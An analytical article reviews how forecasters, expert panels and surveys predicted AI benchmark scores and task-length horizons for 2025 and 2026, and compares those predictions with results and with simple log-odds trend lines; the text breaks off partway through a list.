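In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed, and then revised their numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views on the long-run threats. Most of the 172 questions are about the distant future, but 38 now have answers. The table gives the probabilities participants gave to four AI outcomes that came true, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

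| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. General progress in language models drove all four, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be. The superforecasters erred partly because they used an outdated baseline. Their initial forecasts, made around the time Minerva appeared, gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised these forecasts later in the tournament.

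A trend line fitted to the log-odds of MATH scores in the summer of 2022 would have predicted a score over 99% in 2024, while the experts' final median forecast was 80%. The score reached about 90%, according to a forecaster quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The two predictions missed by similar amounts in percentage points, but the line missed by much more in log-odds. The Olympiad question had no series of past scores to extend, so a trend line could not have given a probability of gold.

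Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This supports trend lines less than it might seem to, because the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and the institute attributes the formula's success partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

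FrontierMath was much harder. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024), and keeps almost all of them unpublished. A program checks the answers. These are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of an olympiad or a very strong undergraduate, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist. Epoch AI later added a harder Tier 4, but forecasts usually refer to the original Tiers 1–3.

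The best models scored 2% at launch. Six weeks later OpenAI announced o3 and reported a far higher score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, entered it as 24% in the AI Digest survey they were running. They called this a best guess because they did not know how much OpenAI had spent on computing and had to interpolate between cost estimates for o3 and for human mathematicians.

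People also questioned how OpenAI got the score. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. It also ran the test without Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why Epoch AI's own score for o3, at most 18.7%, was lower. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and it may have used an early set of 180 problems instead of the later set of 290 that Epoch AI used.

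The jump was large on either figure. The rise from 2% to 24% is 2.74 in log-odds, and the rise from 2% to 18.7% is 2.42. OpenAI's access to the problems can't explain later scores, because Google had no such access and its Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test.

### Why one panel was right and another too low

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 40% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI resolved the question at 40.7%. The 0.7-point difference is well within the standard error of such a score, which is about 3 points.

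The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and o3 was announced partway through. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, which o3 had beaten by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, with a median that must have been at least 40%, because the median of a combined group lies between the medians of its two parts. The combined figure was therefore probably accurate partly because early forecasts that were too low offset late ones that were too high. Some forecasts elsewhere were far too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, and the result fell below their lower quartile of 52%.

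LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked about the same test in mid-2025. The institute chose experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 30% work in computer science, 20% in economics, 15% in industry and 35% in policy. The experts, superforecasters and a sample of the public answer a new survey each month. Each question comes with background, a rule for settling it and usually a baseline. For most numerical questions, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and many explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. To show the full range of opinion, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three numbers and pool the curves. About half of the spread comes from each person's uncertainty and half from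 disagreement between people.

| Median forecast for FrontierMath | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'. LEAP did not ask about the end of 2026, but the midpoint between the experts' forecasts for 2025 and 2027 is 43%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says a personal LEAP forecast of 32% was for the end of 2026. The date is probably a mistake, since 32% is close to the experts' median for 2025 and Todd was more optimistic than most.

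The result for 2025 was just inside the median expert's middle range, which ran from 23% to 41%. The forecasts for later years were far too low. Todd puts the best score at 94% by September 2026, above the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030.

The two panels differed less about 2025 than their medians of 31% and 40% suggest, because the difference in their baselines accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in log-odds. LEAP showed its panellists a baseline of 19%, the best score that Epoch AI had measured by April 2025, while the later AI Digest respondents saw 24%. The LEAP experts forecast a rise of 0.65 in log-odds over eight and a half months, and the AI Digest respondents forecast a rise of 0.75 over a year, so the LEAP experts expected slightly faster progress.

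The panellists went wrong by expecting progress to slow down. Their median forecasts imply that the log-odds of the score would rise by about 0.9 a year during 2025, 0.5 a year over the next two years and 0.3 a year after that. Panellists with low forecasts commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat end of the S-curve. This was a strange conclusion when the score was only 19%, because the curve is steepest at 50%. Others doubted that developers had enough high-quality mathematical data or would try to improve on the benchmark. The AI Digest survey had no questions about 2026 or later, so its success is no evidence that its respondents would have predicted 94%.

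The comparison is also unfair to LEAP, because Epoch AI has corrected the test since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June 2026, fixed 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another five. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on Tiers 1–3.

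If the models had lost a point on every faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old test would have been about 57%, and the experts' forecast of 55% for 2027 would have been close to that maximum. The 40.7% from the end of 2025 would then be equivalent to about 71% on the new test. That 71% is an upper limit, because some models may have given the expected answer despite an error. The experts still expected much slower progress than there was, but the gap between 43% and 94% exaggerates their mistake.

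### A log-odds line for FrontierMath

A forecaster in mid-2025 could have drawn a line through two scores given by Murphy and colleagues, 1.03% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. The calculation takes four steps:

- June 2024: ln(0.0103 / 0.9897) = −4.57
- April 2025: ln(0.19 / 0.81) = −1.45
- Rise per month: (−1.45 + 4.57) / 10 = 0.312
- End of 2025: −1.45 + 8.5 × 0.312 = 1.20, which is a score of 77%

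The result was 40.7%, so the experts' 31% was much closer. For September 2026, the same line gives 98% and the experts' medians imply 39%, so the line is far closer to 94%. The table adds two other lines. Both use the 29% that a Gemini 2.5 model scored in August 2025, after the LEAP survey, and one starts from OpenAI's disputed o3 score.

| Prediction | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
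| Line through June 2024 (1.03%) and April 2025 (19%) | 77% | 98% |
| Line through June 2024 (1.03%) and August 2025 (29%) | 57% | 93% |
| Line through December 2024 (24%) and August 2025 (29%) | 32% | 39% |
| LEAP experts, interpolated for 2026 | 31% | 39% |
| Result | 40.7% | 94% |

The line that starts with o3 almost reproduces the experts' forecasts. The lines that start earlier include the jump when reasoning models arrived, so the jump counts as part of the normal pace. In mid-2025 nobody could tell from the scores alone which starting point was better. Todd recalls being unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and often forecasting halfway between the two rates.

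The faulty problems also explain part of the lines' error for 2025, because the lines assume a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling of 57%, the line through April 2025 gives 51% for the end of the year instead of 77%, and the line through August gives 45% instead of 57%. The 45% figure is close to the result, but no forecaster knew how many problems were faulty.

A trend line would have been useless to the AI Digest respondents who forecast after o3. A line through 1.03% in June 2024 and 24% in December predicts over 99% for the end of 2025.

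Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that once scores on a task start to improve with more computing power, they usually keep improving predictably. Its trend line for FrontierMath reached 70% in the first half of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* checked this forecast by counting the problems that models had already solved. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but across all runs, models had solved 57% at least once. Future models could therefore get most of the way to 70% by solving those same problems more reliably. Epoch AI guessed that the models available then would stay below 70% however many times it ran them.

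The forecast of a 70% score came true in June 2026, but only on the corrected test, and that score may have been impossible on the old one. Traders were less confident about higher scores. In Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, they put the chance at 35% at one point.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on problems from programming contests and gets a new problem set each quarter. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the benchmark's hardest level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the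 median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The two numbers probably come from different quarterly problem sets, on which scores can differ. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard level had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and 53% would mean eight on a set of the same size. Five out of 15 has a 95% interval from about 15% to 58%, so chance could explain the difference. Either score is above the forecast of 14%, and under the rules, the question will resolve at 33% or more even if later sets are harder.

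The same reader noted that when LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem and no other model had solved any. Together, the four had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two more. By that count, the share of problems solved by at least one model rose from 20% to 33%, while the best single-model score rose from 7% to 33%. The result is less dramatic by the first measure, but the experts were forecasting the best single-model score.

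Forecasters had no useful log-odds trend line to extend here, because earlier models had scored zero, which has no finite log-odds, and one correct answer out of 15 is weak evidence of the current level. They could have borrowed a rate from FrontierMath, where scores rose by 1.07 in log-odds between April and the end of 2025, or about 1.5 a year. Starting from 7% in November 2025, that rate gives about 27% at the end of 2026. This would have been closer than the experts' 14% but still too low, and rates do not transfer reliably between benchmarks. Todd, who forecast 23%, later admitted not having fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is about as large on a log-odds scale as one from 10% to 20%.

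### Unsolved problems

The largest forecasting error in mathematics concerns problems that no human had solved. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

It took less than two years, about 28 years less than the researchers' median forecast. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, The Washington Post reported. Todd reports that in September AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

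Other forecasters expected it sooner, but not as early as 2026. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question also requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so its date should be later than one for the solution alone. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

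A trend line could not have predicted the date, because AI's score on famous unsolved problems was zero until it solved one. *AI in 2030* used proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task that more computing power had done little to improve so far, and its method needs some existing progress to extrapolate. FrontierMath scores were the obvious substitute, but they would have helped only a forecaster who believed that success on hard problems with known answers would soon carry over to problems without them. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two.

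## Software and computer-use agents: forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, is also the best evidence on forecasts of agentic benchmarks. Its respondents predicted scores on RE-Bench (machine-learning research), SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and OSWorld (everyday computer use). Their forecasts for Cybench were much too low.

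### The survey and its respondents

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was meant to record people's expectations while commentators were arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall. All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 of the 421 respondents answered each benchmark question. Binksmith and colleagues promoted the survey on X, in the newsletter and through their own networks. Some respondents probably found it through AI researchers they followed who had shared their own forecasts.

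Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. The respondents did not overestimate every score, even though people with these views might be expected to.

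The organisers updated some of the reference scores to include o3 after many people had already answered. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 after it. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped run the survey, and its staff also took part.

| Benchmark | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
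|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

### RE-Bench

In RE-Bench, a model gets working code for seven open-ended machine-learning problems and tries to improve it, for example by making a program for a graphics chip run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In METR's trials, the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22.

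The baseline of 0.61 came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem and using an automatic scorer to pick the best one. The survey's rules allowed this because the attempts cost about $1,300, less than the estimated $1,500 for a human expert's eight hours.

The result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems the question specified. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 0.61 on the other two, its overall score would have been 0.98, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. The forecast of 1.1 would still have been fairly good in either case, but the near-perfect match is partly luck. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them, which would make the forecast too low.

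Some respondents predicted scores that were probably impossible. The estimated maximum score averages 1.82 across the seven problems, and Epoch AI suspects that those who forecast higher scores had not considered this limit.

A score above 1 also does not mean a model can do a researcher's job. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts the model's overall RE-Bench score "substantially below" the company's alert threshold for AI that could accelerate or automate machine-learning research. RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

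### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. Automatic tests then check that the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works. The best score at the end of 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, seven points below the median forecast.

Respondents who expected higher scores had sensible reasons: they thought the tasks suited reasoning models, and they knew that developers worked hard on this benchmark because companies advertised their scores on it. Some also argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a score of 72% is already past the steepest part. Epoch AI found the respondents' arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores did not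 get closer to 90%.

The baseline was also misleading. The survey counted only a model's first attempt at each problem, but Binksmith and colleagues later noted that o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts. The best score under the survey's rules was about 62% at the end of 2024. From 71.7%, the median forecast of 88% implied a rise of 1.06 in log-odds. The same rise from 62% would have given 82.5%, close to the actual result. Respondents may have judged the pace of progress roughly correctly but started from too high a score. This calculation is rough because some respondents reasoned from the older baseline of 55%, which would have pulled the median down.

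The forecast also looks less impressive against the displayed baseline of 71.7%. A prediction of no progress from that score would have missed by nine percentage points, compared with seven for the median forecast. In log-odds, it would have done slightly better than the median, missing by 0.51 instead of 0.55.

Flawed problems are another possible explanation, because even a perfect model will fail a test that rejects correct solutions. But separate analyses put the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10%, which would limit scores to 90–95%, not 81%. In Epoch AI's runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Scores have since risen, and the leaderboard site Steel.dev lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

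The later scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's review of its 2025 predictions, a reader notes that OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, citing flawed tests and models that had seen solutions in training. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass a test that unfairly rejects every other fix. Other models may have a lower maximum score. Even if that maximum were 90%, a model would have to solve 98% of the sound problems to score 88%, which would have made the forecast much more demanding.

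Claude Mythos Preview passed the forecast in April 2026, only about three or four months late. AgentWiki still listed Claude Opus 4.5 in first place on 25 March. The miss was also not much of a surprise, because respondents' 80% intervals contained the result about as often as they did on RE-Bench, where the median forecast was almost exactly right.

### OSWorld

OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications, such as adding page numbers to a document or updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. A model receives screenshots, a text description of the screen, or both, and chooses what to click or type. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them, typically in about two minutes each.

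The best agent at the end of 2024 completed 24.5%, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. Epoch AI initially recorded a result of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the miss to 12.6 percentage points. In log-odds, the result exceeded the forecast by 0.57, almost the same amount by which the SWE-bench Verified result fell short of its forecast.

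Respondents disagreed about what made the tasks hard. Those with high forecasts saw engineering problems that developers could solve with enough time and effort, while those with low forecasts thought models would struggle to understand images of the screen. Epoch AI thinks the second group overstated the difficulty, because a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Few people knew this when they made their forecasts.

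The rise in scores may also reflect changes to the test. The July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and the maintainers later changed another tenth of the task instructions. If the new versions are easier or clearer, a 2024 agent would also have scored higher on them, and the real improvement was smaller than 48 points. The students did the original tasks, so it is also unsafe to conclude that AI had caught up with them.

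### Which forecasters did best

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, in a survey where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

This result is weak evidence about which group is right about the long run. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that high scores lead to machines that can do every job. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. The survey also included few sceptics, since only a tenth of respondents expected human-level machines after 2040.

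Even some of the best forecasters were too optimistic about these tests. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts registered in December 2024 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came tenth, did worst relative to other respondents on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, which they also overestimated.

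Smaller groups made larger errors. In February 2025, ten people answered questions that a Harvard student group had contributed to Metaculus. Their median forecast was 94.2% on *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), and they estimated 1.45 on *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), which asked about RE-Bench. Sixteen forecasters answered an earlier Metaculus question about RE-Bench, *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), and their forecast of 0.933 was too low. A panel of several hundred has an advantage because individual errors partly cancel out, but this doesn't remove an error that most members share, such as a misleading baseline.

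### How the AI 2027 authors graded their predictions

The AI Futures Project also published its own forecasts in April 2025, in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

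The overall pace was about 0.65, but this depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging across categories gives 0.58 to 0.66. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The assessment favors averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it treats as a less direct sign of AI progress.

Their SWE-bench Verified prediction was one of the clearest misses. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, with Claude Opus 4.1, which was about a fifth of the expected rise. No model passed 85% until Claude Mythos Preview, roughly nine months later than predicted. The 72% starting point was probably o3's best-of-five score, so this forecast may have had the same baseline error as the survey.

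The time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the published graph contained an error. The forecasting model produced many possible paths for the length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The graph was meant to show a typical path among those that reached a superhuman AI programmer in March 2027, but its curve rose too fast. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the model and 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

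Both grades are fair. The first applies to the model's assumptions, which held up well in 2025. The second applies to the forecast that readers actually saw, the graph, and anyone who relied on it would have expected much faster progress than there was. Calling the time horizon "on pace" without mentioning the graph would therefore be too generous.

The AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. In a reply to readers, it explained that it had made its estimate for early 2025 before a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. After lowering that estimate, it thought the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. AI's usefulness did grow over the year, so the low grade is partly due to a starting estimate that was too high rather than to slow progress.

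### Did the survey beat a plain extrapolation?

A forecast is more useful if it is more accurate than a trend line fitted to the same data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), published the month after the survey closed, gives trend lines for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, so we can compare the survey forecasts with them on two of the three benchmarks. The survey materials also contain enough earlier scores to draw a simple line for RE-Bench and OSWorld.

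| Benchmark | Survey median | Plain extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 or 1.4 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 58% or 67% | 72.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the survey forecast and the trend line were almost identical, and both were too high. Pimpale and colleagues used published scores that included the correct 62%, but their line still rose to 87%. Progress on the benchmark was therefore slower than the trend. A forecaster with the right baseline could still have overshot by following the line, which complicates the baseline explanation.

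For OSWorld, the simple line starts from GPT-4's 12.24% in April 2024 and passes through 24.5% at the end of November, when the survey opened. Continuing the same rise in log-odds gives 58% at the end of 2025. Dating the second score one month earlier raises that to 67%. With only two points, the line is very sensitive to such changes, but the survey's median forecast was no better.

On RE-Bench, the survey respondents' forecast of 1.1 did come closer to the result than either trend line, although the result covers only five problems and one model. The line from Pimpale and colleagues predicted 0.73, which was far too low, partly because it relied on low-elicitation scores. The survey materials offered a fairer comparison because they reported scores under the same procedure for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.39) and its October 2024 upgrade (0.61). A straight line through those two scores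 reaches about 1.4 by the end of 2025, which is too high.

The survey forecasts were themselves partly based on trends. Many respondents with middling RE-Bench forecasts said they had started from past rates of improvement, and different people extrapolated differently from the same few scores. Their median was therefore partly an average of extrapolations. Averaging helps when nobody knows which extrapolation to trust, as on RE-Bench, but it helps little when most of the plausible ones are wrong in the same direction.

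## How long a task AI can complete: forecasts for 2026

Benchmarks such as OSWorld have a maximum score, which limits how far a forecast can miss. A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure one only up to roughly the length of its longest tasks, and AI models reached that limit by May 2026. METR has since added much longer tasks, but several forecasts for the end of the year refer to the older scale, which no longer covers the best models.

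### From timed tasks to a 50% and an 80% horizon

METR's original tasks came from three sources, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): RE-Bench, a broader collection of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. METR's logistic curve relates a model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs for the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h₅₀ / t)

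Here h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h₅₀, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

For OpenAI's o3, for example, Donahue lists METR's estimates as 120 minutes at a 50% success rate and 30 minutes at 80%. The odds that o3 succeeds therefore halve each time the task length doubles, from 4 to 1 at 30 minutes to 2 to 1 at 60 minutes and 1 to 1 at 120 minutes. The 50% horizon is about four to eight times the 80% horizon for 18 of the 19 models on Donahue's list, and ten times for the other, Claude Opus 4.6.

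A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate.

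The human times can be too long or too short. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lack the background an employee would have on each task, so METR thinks they take longer than a professional would in their own job. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

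### What version 1.1 changed

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that should take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. The extra tasks narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours.

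METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch mattered much less than the new tasks did. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both tools, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with METR's own software, and the other three showed no clear difference.

On 3 March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. Anyone comparing a 2025 forecast with a 2026 result has to allow for all these changes, and their effect depends on which model the forecaster started from.

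| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1, January | Version 1.1, late March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 203 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 293 min |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ended up very close to its original value, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by about half a doubling. Forecasts that started from Claude Opus 4.5 therefore need hardly any adjustment, but forecasts that started from OpenAI's 2025 models may look too low partly because the scale changed.

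### Forecasts before the first results of 2026

In late 2025, a METR employee informally asked colleagues what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had described as an on-trend improvement. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median of a little over 20 hours.

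Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, a seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of about 10 hours by the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time would give about 27 hours. The staff's forecast was therefore closer to the faster trend. Their forecast applied only if METR still reported a comparable measure. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

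Cotra made the 24-hour forecast on 14 January 2026. It implies a doubling time of just under six months, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. Version 1.1 came out two weeks later, but it barely changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't explain why the forecast soon looked too low.

Others bet on the 80% horizon. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* follows a Metaculus question that resolves yes if METR estimates an 80% horizon of at least 3 hours for any model during 2026. One comment called a 59% chance reasonable, and at another time the market price was 86%. Traders were unsure partly because a trend line starting from o3 or GPT-5 ended just under 3 hours. One trader would have bet on the question having no valid answer, because they expected models to soon be too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

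### Claude Opus 4.6 and Cotra's revision

METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, which helps to explain the wide interval.

The 80% horizon was much less dramatic, at 70 minutes. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the version 1.1 results, pointed out that this was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The table extends that line to the dates when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 and, two months later, Claude Mythos Preview.

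| Model | 50% horizon: line | 50% horizon: METR | 80% horizon: line | 80% horizon: METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.6 hours | 12 hours | 79 min | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 hours | at least 16 hours | 97 min | 186 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 was two-thirds of a doubling above the trend line at 50% success and slightly below it at 80%. A real jump in capability would normally raise both. METR also has many tasks of about an hour, where the 80% horizon falls, but the 50% horizon depends on a few very long tasks. Another commenter reported that some METR staff also thought noise had raised the 50% estimate. Only two models define the line, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to doubt that Claude Opus 4.6 broke the trend.

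Cotra based the revision mainly on the model's results on individual tasks, and did not take the 12 hours literally either. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also produced working, though imperfect, versions of projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

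Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December requires a doubling time of about three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same rate for models released since 2024. The revised forecast is close to an extrapolation of that recent trend, while the original forecast was only slightly above the long-run trend. The 12-hour starting estimate may also have been too high. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7.6 hours, as the trend line suggests, the same doubling time gives about 63 hours at the end of December.

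Another reason Cotra expected fast growth is that longer projects are easier to divide among workers. Splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people would slow it down, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project while others did the pieces, and together they might be able to complete projects of any length.

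Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The 100-hour forecast will also be harder to test if most long projects are bundles of shorter ones. METR wants tasks that are hard to split into independent parts, and does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, so it would struggle to find many genuine 100-hour tasks.

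### Two predictions for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its scores on many benchmarks, but METR had not yet published a time horizon for the model. Two analysts predicted it from measures of general capability, and their estimates differed by a factor of five.

Donahue used the method that Ho and colleagues developed for their capability index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 186.6 on Donahue's version of the index, about ten points above Claude Opus 4.6. This score corresponds to tasks of 16.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 2.7 hours at 80%, based on a straight line fitted to the 14 newest models.

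The 50% prediction ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours across six types of curve fitted to all 19 models, with four of the six between 10 and 17. Donahue also tried predicting the horizon from one benchmark at a time, which gave between 5 and 18 hours. The straight line underestimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, putting it at about 9 hours instead of 12. If Claude Mythos Preview exceeded its prediction by the same proportion, its horizon would be about 22 hours.

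The other analyst started from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Donahue, Anthropic calculates it from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The prediction took four steps:

- The index had risen by 15.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and then by 67.4 points a year up to Claude Mythos Preview, 4.28 times as fast.
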